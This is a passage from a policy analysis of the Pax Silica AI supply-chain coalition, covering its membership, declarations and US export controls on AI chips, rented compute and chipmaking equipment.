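Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the official record, Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) gives the same date and the same seven signatories. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the summit but did not sign, as KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported at the time. Other accounts differ. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* dates the declaration to 11 December and counts the Netherlands and the UAE as members of the alliance from the start. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists both as signatories, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*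 counts eleven signatories, perhaps by including states that signed later.

| When | Who joined |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February 2026 | India |
| March 2026 | Sweden, the first EU member state |
| By the end of the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, European Union |
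| 31 July 2026 | Italy |

India signed on the last day of the AI summit it was hosting, sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). Sweden signed in Houston, according to the Serbian broadcaster Pink (*Švedska prva članica EU koja se pridružila inicijativi 'Pax Silica'*). Most of the names for June come from The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Chile and Panama come from a Financial Times report, as summarised by Tao in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, 2026). Italy's date is from Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*.

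The number of members depends on whether Taiwan is counted. The Financial Times reported 24 members in June. Italy's signature would bring that to 25, the August figure in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Bean counts 26, made up of 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan. These figures agree if the 25 signatories are 24 countries and the EU, and Taiwan takes part without having signed. The table lists 24 names, so it is missing one signatory.

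The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”*, 2026). Ten new parties joined the coalition that week (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). They included the EU, for which the European Commission signed. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the step as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty.

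At the same summit, 35 governments signed a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* says the UAE "joined 35 countries", which could mean 36 signatories, but the Japanese ministry and ITIF both give 35 as the total. Signing the Joint Statement does not make a state a member of Pax Silica. Bahrain, for example, signed it but is not on The National's list of members. Reports that give the coalition 35 members confuse the two texts.

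Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months. A simpler explanation than the momentum Amodei hopes for is that the declaration places almost no burden on signatories, so even a small benefit, such as a good relationship with Washington, makes joining worthwhile. In Nordhaus's model, clubs also fill quickly when obligations are light.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The State Department tried to advance the coalition at a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, where ten members signed a new text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They comprise the coalition's seven original signatories and the three states that joined in January and February. None of the members that joined from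 March onwards signed that day.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the whole declaration with the State Department's introduction. It names two categories that the signatories regard as a shared task to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials, knowledge and components, along with the means of producing them, that are essential to AI supply chains. A technology counts as sensitive if hostile actors who obtained it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. It also counts if unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously endanger the signatories' economies or national security.
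- **Critical infrastructure** covers the physical and digital systems on which those supply chains depend, such as ports, transport, communications, energy and the platforms that coordinate them.

The declaration lists no products and does not name the hostile actors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* quotes a source familiar with the matter, who noted that the text does not single out China. Beijing nonetheless objected to "exclusive groupings" the next day.

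The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposes five: pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, cooperation across the supply chain, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and AI security and resilience. The text they signed uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. According to a footnote, the term means artificial intelligence for some participants.

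That footnote came out of the argument with Europe. EU governments had discussed an American draft in the days before the ceremony, and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported concerns about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to the EU's freedom to make its own rules. Key4biz explains the reasons. Some governments wanted objective criteria for "sensitive technologies", because without them Washington could introduce new restrictions and expect its allies to follow. They remembered the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era chip rule that would have treated some EU countries worse than others, which the Trump administration withdrew before it took effect. The Commission wanted a note tying "superintelligence" to artificial intelligence, which the EU's AI Act already defines. Several governments also suspected that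 a working group on pro-innovation policy would be used to press for changes to the AI Act.

The published text meets one of these objections with a footnote on terminology, but the definitions remain broad and the pro-innovation group is still on the list.

On 11 November EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate, but not yet to sign. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). There is no confirmation that any of the four has signed. On 3 December Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still listed the signatories as the United States and nine partners, but Bureaucracy Times is a small news site and may only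 have repeated the original announcement. The Dutch signature matters most for a club because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based in the Netherlands.

### Which test the ten signatories pass

The table compares the ten November signatories against three of the four admission tests. The fourth test requires a stated standard, which Pax Silica does not have. The table draws on two published indices, the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2024* and Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025*. The last column gives one or two examples of what each country contributes.

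| Signatory | Democracy Index | Freedom House | Mutual-defence treaty with the US | Place in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Full democracy | Free | Yes | Minerals |
| India | Flawed democracy | Partly Free | No | Engineers, a large market |
| Israel | Flawed democracy | Free | No | Chip design |
| Japan | Full democracy | Free | Yes | Chipmaking equipment |
| Qatar | Authoritarian | Not Free | No | Energy, investment |
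| Singapore | Flawed democracy | Partly Free | No | Shipping, investment |
| South Korea | Flawed democracy | Free | Yes | Memory chips |
| UAE | Authoritarian | Not Free | No | Data centres, investment |
| United Kingdom | Full democracy | Free | Yes | Chip design |
| United States | Flawed democracy | Free | – | Chip design, equipment, frontier models |

Eight of the ten are democracies by the first index. If a club required a Freedom House rating of Free, only six would qualify, and India would be excluded. A club of democracies that wanted India, the world's most populous country, would have a strong motive to pick the first index. An outside measure therefore does little to settle who is admitted if the members choose which measure to use.

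The treaty test fits the group even less well, since only four of the other nine countries have a mutual-defence treaty with the United States. Several of the rest have close military ties with it, though, including Qatar, which hosts the largest American base in the Middle East. All ten have a useful place in the supply chain, which is the only test in the table that the whole group passes.

Qatar and the UAE are the hardest countries to reconcile with a description of Pax Silica as an alliance of democracies, but there are commercial and strategic reasons to include them. Both have cheap energy and large state investment funds, and Bean expects the UAE's Mubadala to help finance Pax Silica projects alongside SoftBank of Japan and Temasek of Singapore. Leaving them out might also push them towards Chinese suppliers, as supporters of diffusion warn.

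The first objection to admitting the two monarchies is the risk of seizure and theft, which Winter-Levy reported as a concern among supporters of a small club. Their membership also fits badly with Amodei's plan, which requires entrants to reject AI-powered repression. Pax Silica admitted them before Sweden, Germany or the Netherlands, and none of its texts covers how a member may use AI on its own population. The United States could still impose conditions through chip licences, but these would be part of a bilateral deal in which the other members would have no say.

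Canada, by contrast, is not on the lists of signatories, although it ranks among the full democracies, belongs to NATO, shares intelligence with Washington and has large mineral reserves. It appears on the 2020 CNAS list and among the certain members of Winter-Levy's club. Canadian officials attended the December 2025 summit as guests, according to both NE Global and Elcano. Bean notes that the exclusion of Canada and Mexico is a common criticism but does not explain why they were excluded. The trade dispute between Washington and Ottawa, which was under way when the coalition began, may be one cause, but Canada may also have had its own reasons not to sign.

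Whatever the reason, Canada's absence weakens the incentive for others. Amodei expects outsiders to change their behaviour to get in, but they will do so only if they know what admission requires and believe that meeting those requirements would be enough. Canada passes every plausible test and remains outside, while other states joined within weeks. The Brazilian or Indonesian government could reasonably conclude that admission depends mostly on its relations with the White House.

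Practice has moved away from the small club that Winter-Levy sketched in 2024. Two of the four countries that club would have excluded, India and the UAE, are now members of Pax Silica. Of the four it would certainly have included, only Australia and the United Kingdom are on the lists of members. The State Department has built something closer to the rival strategy that he called diffusion.

### What the texts promise

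None of the three Pax Silica texts contains the word "shall", which treaties usually use to mark an obligation. The texts contain a few statements of intention and more affirmations, which commit a government to an opinion but not to an action.

| Text | Closest thing to a promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology | Who is a trusted partner, which products, on what terms |
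| Same | They "intend" to cooperate further on investment security and act on unfair trade practices "as appropriate" | Everything that "appropriate" covers |
| Joint Statement, June 2026 | They "plan to deepen cooperation" on supply chains and will "explore" exporting AI technology jointly | Projects, money and dates |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | They are "resolved" to establish working groups | Membership, deadlines, powers and budgets of the groups |

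The December access clause is the most important for a club, because it is the only one that offers members something they could not get from a published document. But it promises only an effort, and the declaration does not mention export licences. India's signature therefore gave Indian firms no right to chips. Export licensing remains a matter of US law, and signing the declaration does not change a country's position under it. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that, on the day of the San Francisco ceremony, the US Commerce Department released a rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in third-country data centres. The rule places new burdens on some of the states that had just signed.

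The November text is vaguer than the first declaration about the access members receive, but more specific about the restraint they owe each other. It only recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", in an opening clause. On protection, it defines two categories and states that the vigilance of all strengthens the security of each. A government deciding whether to sign in San Francisco would have noticed the difference, which may help explain why the Europeans hesitated.

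Neither declaration requires members to adopt export controls. On enforcement, members mention only cooperating on their "respective policies", meaning the rules each already has. NE Global published a blunter version of the December text, which refers to undue control by "countries or entities of concern", to "state-backed overcapacity" and to networks free from such countries' control. The official Australian text has none of these phrases. If the NE Global version was an earlier draft, the negotiators removed the passages aimed most directly at outsiders.

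The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by the Japanese ministry, differs most from Amodei's coalition. Its signatories support regulation that promotes growth and lets companies "test, deploy, and scale" AI, and they want to expand access to computing power and to both open and closed models. It has no rule on testing for dangerous capabilities. The text forbids nothing, so a signatory could still require such tests, but Pax Silica's only recorded common position on regulation so far favours lighter rules.

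The three texts also do not provide for voting, a secretariat, dues, inspections, dispute settlement, suspension or withdrawal. Members have no obligations, so they hardly need a withdrawal clause and would gain nothing from one. The earlier calculation about notice periods assumed that membership gave a state something it could lose.

### Critics and defenders

Bean summarises the usual complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent in its choice of members. The first complaint is correct. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration has no legal force, according to a Euronews report cited by Tao. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* makes the same point about the November text, which assigns no funds and does not divide production capacity among the signatories.

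The complaint that Pax Silica revolves around Washington reflects practical concerns as well as wounded pride. France has been the harshest European critic and, according to Tao's summary, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". Global Times had an interest in repeating that line, but more measured European authors share the worry. Elcano argues that a fragmented Europe suits American strategy and that the lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining power. Key4biz accepts that Europe gains shared information and better preparation for supply disruptions, but warns that European governments may later have to coordinate their restrictions with Washington without equivalent guarantees of access to technology or investment. In the joining condition, C could then rise after a state has joined while B stays the same.

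The European worry is hard to test because the working groups will do the detailed work and have not yet produced any. If a group drew up a common list of sensitive technologies, the declaration would be much more like a club agreement, but the list would also give substance to the European worry. The declaration therefore cannot satisfy both the critics who find it too weak and those who find it too intrusive.

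Bean defends Pax Silica as, for all its faults, the multi-country group best placed to sustain American technological leadership, a goal that both US parties share. He notes that no country has all the hardware, networks, minerals, electricity and water that AI needs. A flexible declaration combined with bilateral agreements lets Washington ask each partner for what that partner is good at. A binding treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and Congress or the European Parliament might have rejected it.

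The membership supports part of this argument. The home governments of all the main equipment makers and memory producers have joined the coalition, and Taiwan takes part in some form. The Global Partnership on AI had many of the same countries, but it dealt with research on responsible use and never with who could buy the equipment. That partnership is a weak standard of comparison, though. Having the right members is useful only if they agree on something difficult, and so far they have put off the difficult questions.

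Bean, too, thinks the coalition must produce results, and he finds few tangible ones beyond the Joint Statement. These include a training initiative with Stanford University, plans for an AI industrial zone in the Philippines, and Pax Pass, a pilot project in Panama to track cargo and improve customs checks. Pax Pass might help enforce export controls by tracking chips and minerals in real time. Its second phase would include Indonesia, which has not joined the coalition, so its benefits are not reserved for members. Bean writes that the request to Congress for Pax Pass was $50 billion, but he almost certainly meant $50 million, the figure Bureaucracy Times reports.

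He proposed judging the coalition on its first anniversary, in December 2026, by whether there were concrete investments, contracts to buy specific minerals, construction under way, or money in the US budget. Nine days before the anniversary, Bureaucracy Times reported open questions about who would finance and monitor the Panama project and a proposed $250 million fund.

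## Chips and rented computing power: country lists, licences and thresholds

After Pax Silica's declarations, US export law still determines who gets advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sorts countries into lists and sets different licence rules for each. Such a list can serve much the same purpose as a club's membership roll. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the closest US law has come to a club agreement, although the United States wrote it alone and never enforced it.

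### From order to delivery

Export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. They also cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if the performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The H100 has about three times the TPP of 4,800 and three times the performance density of 5.92.

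Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company orders 2,000 H100s. Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, the exporter goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Classify the chip.** Its TPP and density put the H100 in the most tightly controlled category.
2. **Check the destination and the owner.** Malaysia is on the list of countries that need a licence. The exporter also has to find out where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, because a Chinese-owned firm counts as Chinese wherever it operates.
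3. **Ask who will use the chips.** If the data centre rents computing power to others, the exporter needs to know about those customers too.
4. **Look for an exemption.** If the buyer belonged to an American company, the exporter could ship without a licence and report the sale to BIS the following month. This buyer does not.
5. **Apply.** BIS consults other departments, traditionally Defense, Energy and State. Some applications start with a presumption of approval and some with a presumption of denial, while BIS decides others, including Malaysia's, case by case.
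6. **Deliver, and keep watching.** If the data centre later resells the chips, or rents them to customers that the rules restrict, it may need a new licence.

American law applies to these chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. A chip remains subject to US export controls after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review (2026).

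BIS lists countries in tables, in groups labelled by letter and number. Group A:5 contains close partners, and group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In July 2026 BIS improved the United Arab Emirates' standing by deleting an X from two columns of one table and adding an X to another (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). No other country had to agree, and BIS did not have to invite comments first.

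A club's members would normally have a say in whom it admits, but Japan and Germany have no say in which countries the United States puts on its lists. The next administration can remove a country as easily as this one added it. The lists can therefore be changed quickly, but a government has little reason to base its AI policy on its current place in them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mainly on which of three groups a country was in.

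| Group | Countries | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States | Generally no licence, once the buyer had signed a certificate |
| Middle | All countries in neither of the other groups | Small orders after notice to BIS; larger ones by licence, up to a national cap; more for authorised companies |
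| Embargoed | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | The existing strict controls |

BIS gave two reasons, neither of which was democracy, for choosing the 18 favoured destinations outside the United States. Their governments had taken steps to stop chips from leaking to others, and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. The middle group included India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed noted in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU, so the rule divided the European single market between the first two groups.

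Pax Silica would also have been split between the two groups. Of the ten states that signed the San Francisco Declaration, five were in the favoured group and five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) were in the middle one. Canada was in the favoured group but is not on the lists of Pax Silica members.

The certificate is the part that most resembles a club rule, because it would have given companies a benefit on condition that they denied it to outsiders. A company in a favoured country would have promised not to pass its chips to firms from outside the group, and not to rent such firms enough compute to train a frontier model. The company and its ultimate parent both had to be headquartered in the group, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company would not have qualified. These promises bound only companies, and the governments of the favoured countries had promised nothing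 and could not vote on the rules.

The cap for the middle group was the equivalent of 50,000 advanced processors per country, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double it to 100,000 by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its policies on export control, clean energy and technology security with American ones. These were explicit terms for partial membership, and Pax Silica has no equivalent. If an advanced processor means an H100, 50,000 of them come to about 790 million TPP. BIS meant to count in TPP, so a country buying newer and faster chips would have reached its cap with fewer of them.

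Companies could also obtain more chips by becoming "validated end users", which required a security review of their ownership, staff, suppliers and protection against hackers. Each then had its own allocation, and its chips no longer counted towards the national cap, as an example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) shows. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that one validated end user from the middle group could receive the computing power of over 300,000 H100s, more than six times the cap for its whole country.

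That ratio suggests that BIS cared more about how well a data centre was protected than about how much compute a country held in total. A government in the middle group might have disagreed with that priority, since a few large firms, some of them American, could have ended up with most of the country's compute.

The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination, and strict security for storing them abroad. Published weights were exempt. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a hospital in India could have used the best American models without drawing on India's chip allocation.

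BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced only parts of it. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The rule was formally rescinded in November 2026. The caps were never applied to any country, so it remains a matter of opinion whether they would have drawn governments towards Washington or towards Chinese suppliers.

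### The control on rented computing power

The rule that rescinded it also introduced the most extensive controls of the Trump administration so far. BIS announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, the day of the San Francisco ceremony. The rule took effect on 19 November. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, which is unusual for an export rule.

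The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting access abroad to advanced AI chips they are not allowed to buy. BIS regulates exports, so the rule applies to the supply of hardware. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if it knows or has reason to know that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

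A total of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, each rated at 15,832. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure, about 750, from the news site TechCrunch. The old national cap was about 66 times as high. A training run that takes three months on 50,000 H100s would take more than 16 years on 758 at the same efficiency. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough chips to run experiments or serve a modest number of users, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

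The cap limited the total that one country's ordinary companies could own, whereas the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of centres. Going above the threshold requires a licence, which BIS may grant. The threshold also stays at 12 million TPP as hardware improves, so 379 chips twice as powerful as the H100 would reach it.

Data centres have to check who owns and controls their customers and show exporters that they have checked. They also have to find out whom the customer is acting for. If a company in, say, Singapore rents compute to train a model for a Chinese firm, the compute counts as provided to the Chinese firm. Lawyers disagree about what happens when a data centre refuses to supply the information. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026)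 is slightly more lenient, describing the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

"Commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. Chinese shopping and social media companies can therefore keep renting large amounts of compute for them, provided that the systems generate no text, images, sound, video or software and BIS receives the required report.

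Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also maintains that an older control always covered deals that gave a Chinese company remote use of more than half of a data centre's capacity, and it encourages companies that read the law differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. If BIS is right, some contracts that data-centre owners in partner states signed with their lawyers' approval may have been illegal from the start.

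### Who needs a licence now

Under the new rule, most countries no longer face the Diffusion Rule's general licence requirement for chips, but the US government can impose one on a country if it thinks too many chips are being diverted through there. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that need licences, up from about 40.

| Destination | Licence for advanced AI chips | How BIS reviews applications |
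|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for certain less powerful chips going to China and Macau |
| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4, unless also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States | Case by case |
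| UAE | Yes, except for the government and approved companies | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries | No, apart from the data-centre control and other rules on particular users | – |

Singapore, Israel and the UAE do not fit easily with the view that Pax Silica is a club, because all three had signed the San Francisco Declaration only days before the rule took effect. Each country has a different problem with the rule.

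Of the five newly listed countries, only Singapore appears on the lists of Pax Silica members. BIS says it listed all five because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there are more likely to end up with someone other than the buyer. When it reviews an application, it considers how good the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS. These criteria make sense for a busy port, but they don't cover whether the government is friendly.

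A Singaporean cloud company and a Chinese one now face the same formal standard, case-by-case review, for the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Chips going to China come with extra conditions, and Singapore is much better placed for newer chips. But Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, gets a less favourable standard than countries that have needed licences for years. Microsoft can receive chips for a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one.

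The rule disadvantages Israel in chip design, which is what the country contributes to the supply chain. Factories and packaging firms must obtain a licence before they hand over certain advanced chips, whatever the destination, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Only companies from Taiwan and from country groups A:1 and A:5 can be authorized, and Israel is in neither group. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers without individual approval will face immediate disruption. They can apply for approval, but designers from eligible countries may not need it.

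The UAE did better because the November rule preserves the exemptions that came with the UAE's licence requirement. Holland & Knight lists that requirement as new, but the July rule already contained it.

The rule can be defended on the grounds that Singapore, Israel and the UAE still have access to American chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule does not ban the chips from data centres in allied countries. Even EU member states, which trade most goods freely, require licences for some exports to each other's companies. But Pax Silica's signatories had said they would try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and Singapore's access became harder within the week. Signing did not protect Singapore from new controls, and it got at most a few days' notice of them.

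### Chip deals in the Gulf

The UAE owes its position to a bilateral agreement. In May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica existed, it concluded a deal with Washington on cooperation in AI and semiconductors, and the July 2026 rule put part of that deal into law. The rule divides buyers in the UAE into three classes:

- **Government agencies**, including the armed forces, may receive advanced AI chips without a licence. State-owned companies may not.
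- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries have the same freedom. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.
- **Two Emirati companies**, G42 and its affiliate Core42, have it until 6 April 2027. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, has 30 days to answer.

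The deadline for G42 and Core42 shows that this arrangement is far from openness among members. An Emirati firm keeps its privilege automatically only if it stops being Emirati in some legal sense. Most of the other companies on the list are already American. The UAE gains data centres, jobs and quick access to compute, but firms accountable to the US government will control much of the infrastructure on its territory.

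BIS's reasons for the favourable treatment include the UAE's help against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and an export control system that BIS regards as a model for the region. An American export control officer works in the country. BIS does not mention democracy or Pax Silica among its reasons. In terms of the joining condition, the UAE negotiated its own B and C with the supplier, and coalition membership added little to either.

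A state can also obtain chips without joining Pax Silica. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Saudi Arabia is not on the lists of Pax Silica members. If its own deal can get it what the UAE gets, it has little to gain from joining.

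There is still a reasonable case for separate deals. A large buyer with a record of close ties to China may warrant stricter terms than a small one, and G42 and other Gulf companies had to accept conditions that no coalition of 25 parties would have agreed on as quickly. The drawback is that every government learns to bargain directly with the White House.

### H200 sales to China and the OVERWATCH bill

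China itself can buy some chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

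Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of any chip model, such as the H200, to China and Macau may total at most half the quantity that American customers receive. The seller has to show that it is not using production capacity needed for American orders, the buyer has to screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. These conditions protect American customers from shortages but give Japanese or British customers no priority over Chinese ones.

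The United States licenses sales of H200s to China but restricts how many of them a Chinese company can rent in Malaysia. This is odd, because the owner of a rented chip can switch it off and the seller of a chip cannot, so renting should be less restricted than buying. The best explanation is that foreign data centres also offer chips newer than the H200, which Chinese firms cannot buy, and that nobody in Washington reliably knew who was using them. Even so, the sales policy increases the American compute available to Chinese companies while the November rule reduces it, and a government asked to join the restrictions could fairly ask which of the two represents American policy.

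Some members of Congress want to take part of the decision away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Amodei supports, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. Its sponsor is Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee approved the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending when Amodei wrote in June.

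By giving Congress a veto over sales, such a law would make club members more confident that the United States will not sell to outsiders what its partners have agreed to withhold. That is the hardest promise for the United States to make credibly. However, the bill would not assure partners of their own supply, and Congress could still let a sale through.

### Wide sales or tight controls

The Trump administration is also trying to increase exports. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government supports the packages it chooses with diplomacy and finance. Export controls still apply, so the chips in a package for Singapore would need a licence unless the recipient was American.

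Supporters of wide chip sales point to dependence as well as revenue. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips and American software will find it expensive to change supplier, and it will need replacements every few years. This gives Washington influence that it would lose if the country built around Huawei instead. BIS accepted part of this case even in the Diffusion Rule, writing that foreign firms might find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need large data centres abroad to stay ahead.

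BIS made the case for control in the same document. It argued that every chip or set of weights that leaves the United States adds some risk of theft or diversion, even if it goes to an ally with good export controls. It considered stolen weights the greater danger. On this view, selling widely is safe only if the largest clusters stay in places that few thieves can reach.

Evidence on smuggling suggests that a licence requirement is not enough by itself. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about 13 times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country. The authorities have caught only a small part of these chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is about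 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of the estimate.

Larger suspected cases are harder to prove. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data-centre customer under investigation in Washington, reportedly came to $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. No court has tested these allegations. If they are even partly true, a single customer could matter more than dozens of ordinary smugglers.

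China would presumably have bought far more chips if it could have done so openly, so the controls do have some effect. But the evidence suggests that a country's place on a list is a poor guide to where its chips end up. A well-run data centre in Malaysia may be a safer customer than a careless one in a favoured country. The Diffusion Rule's company authorisations allowed for this, and so do the November rule's customer checks, but the November rule leaves most of the checking to exporters and data centres, which lose business if they check too carefully.

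The US Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of US controls and may also restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Import restrictions resemble the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club more closely than a refusal to sell chips does.

Pressure of this kind may already be having some effect. In the week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia could then check whether the power use matches the chips imported, without knowing anything about the customers. But BIS has not yet explained how it will judge applications from data centres with Chinese customers, or what happens to those that apply on time but have no answer by 17 February.

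## Chipmaking equipment: agreement among the supplier states

A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips can try to make its own, so chip controls achieve little in the long run without controls on the machines that make chips. The United States wrote its chip rules alone, but it cannot control the machines alone because Dutch and Japanese firms make many of them.

### Why one holdout is enough

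A government can block a technology by itself if only its own firms make it. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. The Dutch have kept these machines out of China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and no other supplier country had to join them.

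Most other equipment has more than one source. ASML and Japan's Nikon both sell immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and American and Japanese firms compete to sell the tools that deposit and etch thin layers of material. Blocking a sale therefore requires every government with a capable supplier to refuse it, because otherwise the buyer can buy from another country.

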